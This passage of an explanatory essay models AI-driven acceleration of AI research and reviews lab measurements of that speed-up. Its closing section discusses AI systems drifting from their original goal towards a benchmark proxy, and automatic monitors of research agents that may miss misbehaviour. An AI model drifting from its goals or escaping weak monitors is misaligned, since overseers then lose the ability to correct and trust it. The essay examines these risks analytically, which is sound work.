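Burtsev calls the proportional rate at which f falls the *hardening* of the frontier, σ. If σ is 2.5, an advance of 0.01 in capability slows further progress by about 2.5 per cent. The recursive gain, a, is the proportional rate at which the boost would rise if the organisation could use everything its AI produced. Some of the AI's ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model, so the organisation gets only a share χ of the gain. If a is 3 and χ is 0.88, the same advance of 0.01 eventually speeds up research by about 2.6 per cent. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving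 a small net increase in speed.

To see how this plays out over time, compare two identical research programmes, one of which has a small lead ξ. If v is the current speed of progress, then

rate of change of ξ = −v·σ·ξ(t) + v·χ·a·ξ(t−τ)

The first term is negative feedback, since the leader faces harder problems. The second is positive feedback, since the leader also has better tools, after a delay. The lead grows if the second effect is stronger, which means that

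R = χ·a/σ

is greater than 1. Burtsev calls R the *recursive reproduction number*, and it resembles the number of people whom each infected person infects in an epidemic.

R does not depend on baseline productivity, because v multiplies both terms. Doubling the research budget doubles the speed of progress but does not change how much each improvement helps the next relative to the rising difficulty. A laboratory can therefore progress very fast with R below 1, or slowly with R above 1.

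Feedback can enlarge a lead even when R is below 1. If an outside advantage, such as a better supply of chips, keeps adding to the lead at a steady rate, the lead settles at 1/(1−R) times the size it would reach without feedback. When R is 0.75, the lead ends up four times as large.

### A worked case with a gain of 3

In Burtsev's reference case, capability x is 0 today and 1 at the frontier, the most that current research methods could achieve. Without AI's help, the speed of progress falls in proportion to (1−x)², so the hardening is 2/(1−x). The surviving share χ rises from a half towards 1 as AI gets better at research. The table shows the result for a gain of 3. The last two columns give the speed as a multiple of today's, ignoring the delay.

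| Capability x | Surviving share χ | Realised gain χ·a | Hardening σ | R | Speed without feedback | Speed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

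R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the frontier, and falls back to almost 0.75 by the halfway point. It rises at first because more of the AI's work survives, then falls because discoveries get harder faster than the AI can compensate.

Nobody watching the speed would notice when R passed 1, because the speed rises by only about 2 per cent while R is above 1, between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale. But without the feedback, the speed would have fallen by nearly 40 per cent over the same range. Burtsev therefore warns against judging the loop by how fast a benchmark score is rising.

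He runs the model with several gains and a half-year delay. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

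Burtsev chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, so these dates are not forecasts. He says that no direct measurements establish the gain, the hardening or how quickly the surviving share rises. The 24 years in the top row come from expert surveys that put AGI at around 2050. The experts may already have allowed for AI's help with research. If so, using their date for the case without feedback counts some of that help twice.

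In the table, raising the gain from 3 to 6 shortens the time to AGI by about a third, but it shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence by more than three-quarters. People could therefore guess fairly well when AGI will arrive and still be badly wrong about how soon superintelligence will follow.

The frontier may also move. Suppose a new method raises it from 1 to 1.5 when capability is at 0.5. The hardening halves from 4 to 2, and R rises from 0.74 to about 1.5. So a loop that has faded can start to amplify improvements again without any change in the AI itself.

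### Delay sets a speed limit

A longer delay could make a stable shower loop unstable, but Burtsev's delay can't do this because it is in the positive loop. When R is exactly 1, a steady lead gains as much from better tools as it loses to harder problems. Because the lead is steady, it was the same size half a year ago as it is now, so the balance doesn't depend on how old the tools are.

Delay does limit how fast a lead can grow once R is above 1. Suppose it grows at a steady rate λ, so that it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ) when the current tools were designed. Substituting this into the equation for ξ and dividing by v·σ gives

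1 + λ/(v·σ) = R·e^(−λτ)

The left side is greater than 1 for any growing lead, so R·e^(−λτ) must be too. It follows that λ is always less than ln(R)/τ, and the lead can't double in less than

τ·ln(2)/ln(R)

If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, no matter how many researchers and computers the laboratory has. If R is 2, it takes at least half a year. Halving the delay halves both minimum times.

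A lead may grow far more slowly than this. At the peak of the reference case, where R is about 1.06, the limit is about six years. But research in that case is so slow that a small lead would take more than a century to double, and R stays above 1 for only about five years.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

Laboratories benefit from one another's improvements because they publish papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's models. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.25, on the same scale, from improvements at each of the other two. If all three improve by the same small amount, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times that amount. Because this is more than 1, the group amplifies improvements, although no laboratory could do so alone.

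The improvements have to travel in both directions. For two laboratories with the same internal number s, where improvements pass one way with strength p and the other way with strength q, the joint number is

s + √(p·q)

If s is 0.8 and both strengths are 0.3, the joint number is 1.1. If one laboratory copies the other and gives nothing back, q is zero and the joint number stays at 0.8, however much it copies. Burtsev's general version, which he proves for networks without delay, uses the largest eigenvalue of a table of such strengths.

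He also compares two invented research communities. In the first, three laboratories rely mainly on their own work, and the leading one starts with an R of 1. This community takes 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In the second, all three laboratories have an R below 1 but share a great deal. This community puts in 20 per cent less effort but takes only 2.8 years. A regulator that examined each laboratory separately would judge the second community to be safer. The parameters are again illustrative, and nobody has measured how much one real laboratory's improvements speed up another's research.

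### Is the loop strong enough now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question using quantities that AI companies could measure. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. They point out that Good's conclusion may not follow even if research is fully automated, because ideas may get harder to find or bottlenecks may weaken the loop.

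The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an AI model of the same capability. Higher efficiency raises capability, which adds to research effort, which raises efficiency further. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The first number, the return to research, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second number is how much capability, measured by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises with efficiency. The index combines many benchmarks, and the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The third number is the percentage by which each extra point increases research effort. The product of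 the three numbers exceeds 1 only if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

There is hardly any direct evidence on that last number, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

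This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The published estimates cited range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the method and on what is counted. The table shows the product of the three numbers recalculated for two of these estimates. The lower productivity figures come from a survey of technical workers by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
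|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination gives a product above 1, and other uncertainties would lower it. Human work is only part of research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort by less than a factor of four. Research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grow faster but efficiency doesn't, the return to research is lower.

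### Growth spurts

The three numbers can also change as progress continues. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They expect spurts where results are easy to check, as when a program has to run faster and still give the same answer.

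A lasting acceleration in such tasks might still change little outside AI laboratories, because the loop requires only the skills that help with AI research. If AI gets very good at optimising algorithms but not at messier kinds of work, algorithmic efficiency could rise rapidly with little effect on the economy.

A shortage of computing power can also hold back progress. Burtsev gives an example in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. If the supply starts at just enough for AGI, it takes about 18 years to grow 100-fold, even if the software is ready much sooner. If it starts at eight times what AGI needs, the wait is about 10 years.

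Money can loosen this limit through another positive loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation because it is slower and because estimating it would require several more numbers. Including it would make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach.

### What AI companies have measured

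Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders have to learn this mostly from what AI companies choose to report about themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

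Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal records, and there is no standard method for this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast.

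In November 2026, METR published a more direct measurement in a review of Anthropic's pace of development. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives the main figures. Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and did not think growth in computing power explained the speed-up.

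The table compares this with other recent figures.

| What changed | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | Anthropic's own records |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | About 4-fold | Staff's own estimates |
| Speed of work with the latest model, October 2026 | Up to 12-fold | Highest estimates in informal staff polls |
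| Pace of model improvement, October 2026 | 1.9-fold | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |

Activity has grown much more than results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, gives one reason to discount the staff's estimates. METR's research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the estimates are accurate, the overall pace could still rise much less. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

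Anthropic has run into this limit. Human review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later study by the company, in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If so, doubling the agents' speed would shorten a session by 10 per cent, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40 per cent. In Burtsev's model, these waits lengthen the delay. If reviewers are so busy that they never get to some useful work, the surviving share also falls. His reference case assumes that this share rises.

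METR's estimate also has weaknesses. It may exaggerate progress because it is based on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR's figure is more independent than Anthropic's index, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

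Even if the doubling was measured accurately, it would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research inputs already had to triple every year to maintain the old pace. Those inputs may have kept growing while AI added to them, and progress might have slowed if they had not. The same doubling could therefore come from a loop with R below 1 and a rising budget, or from a loop with R above 1 and a fixed budget.

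A company could tell these apart by giving similar teams the same computing power but different generations of AI assistant, then measuring how much each team improves the next model. R would be above 1 if each generation sped up research more than rising difficulty slowed it. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for simpler figures, such as how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models.

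### Speed without a direction

Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes this condition, but nothing in the growth models corresponds to it.

These growth models and measurements describe capability with one or two numbers and leave out what the system uses it for. A system that keeps its original goal and one that has drifted towards a proxy can follow the same curve. The curve might rise faster for the second system if the benchmarks reward the proxy. A faster feedback loop also means more modifications each month, and each one may carry a small risk of changing the goal, as in the earlier calculation for self-modifying programs.

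According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. The figures don't include what the monitors missed, so a low rate of blocked actions could mean either well-behaved agents or a weak monitor.

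Burtsev's model can include a review of this kind, but only through its effect on speed. Reviewers' time adds to the delay, and the work they reject lowers the surviving share. At the peak of the reference case, lowering that share from 88 to 83 per cent brings R just below 1. The result is the same whether reviewers reject the changes that would corrupt the system's goal or let those through and reject harmless ones.
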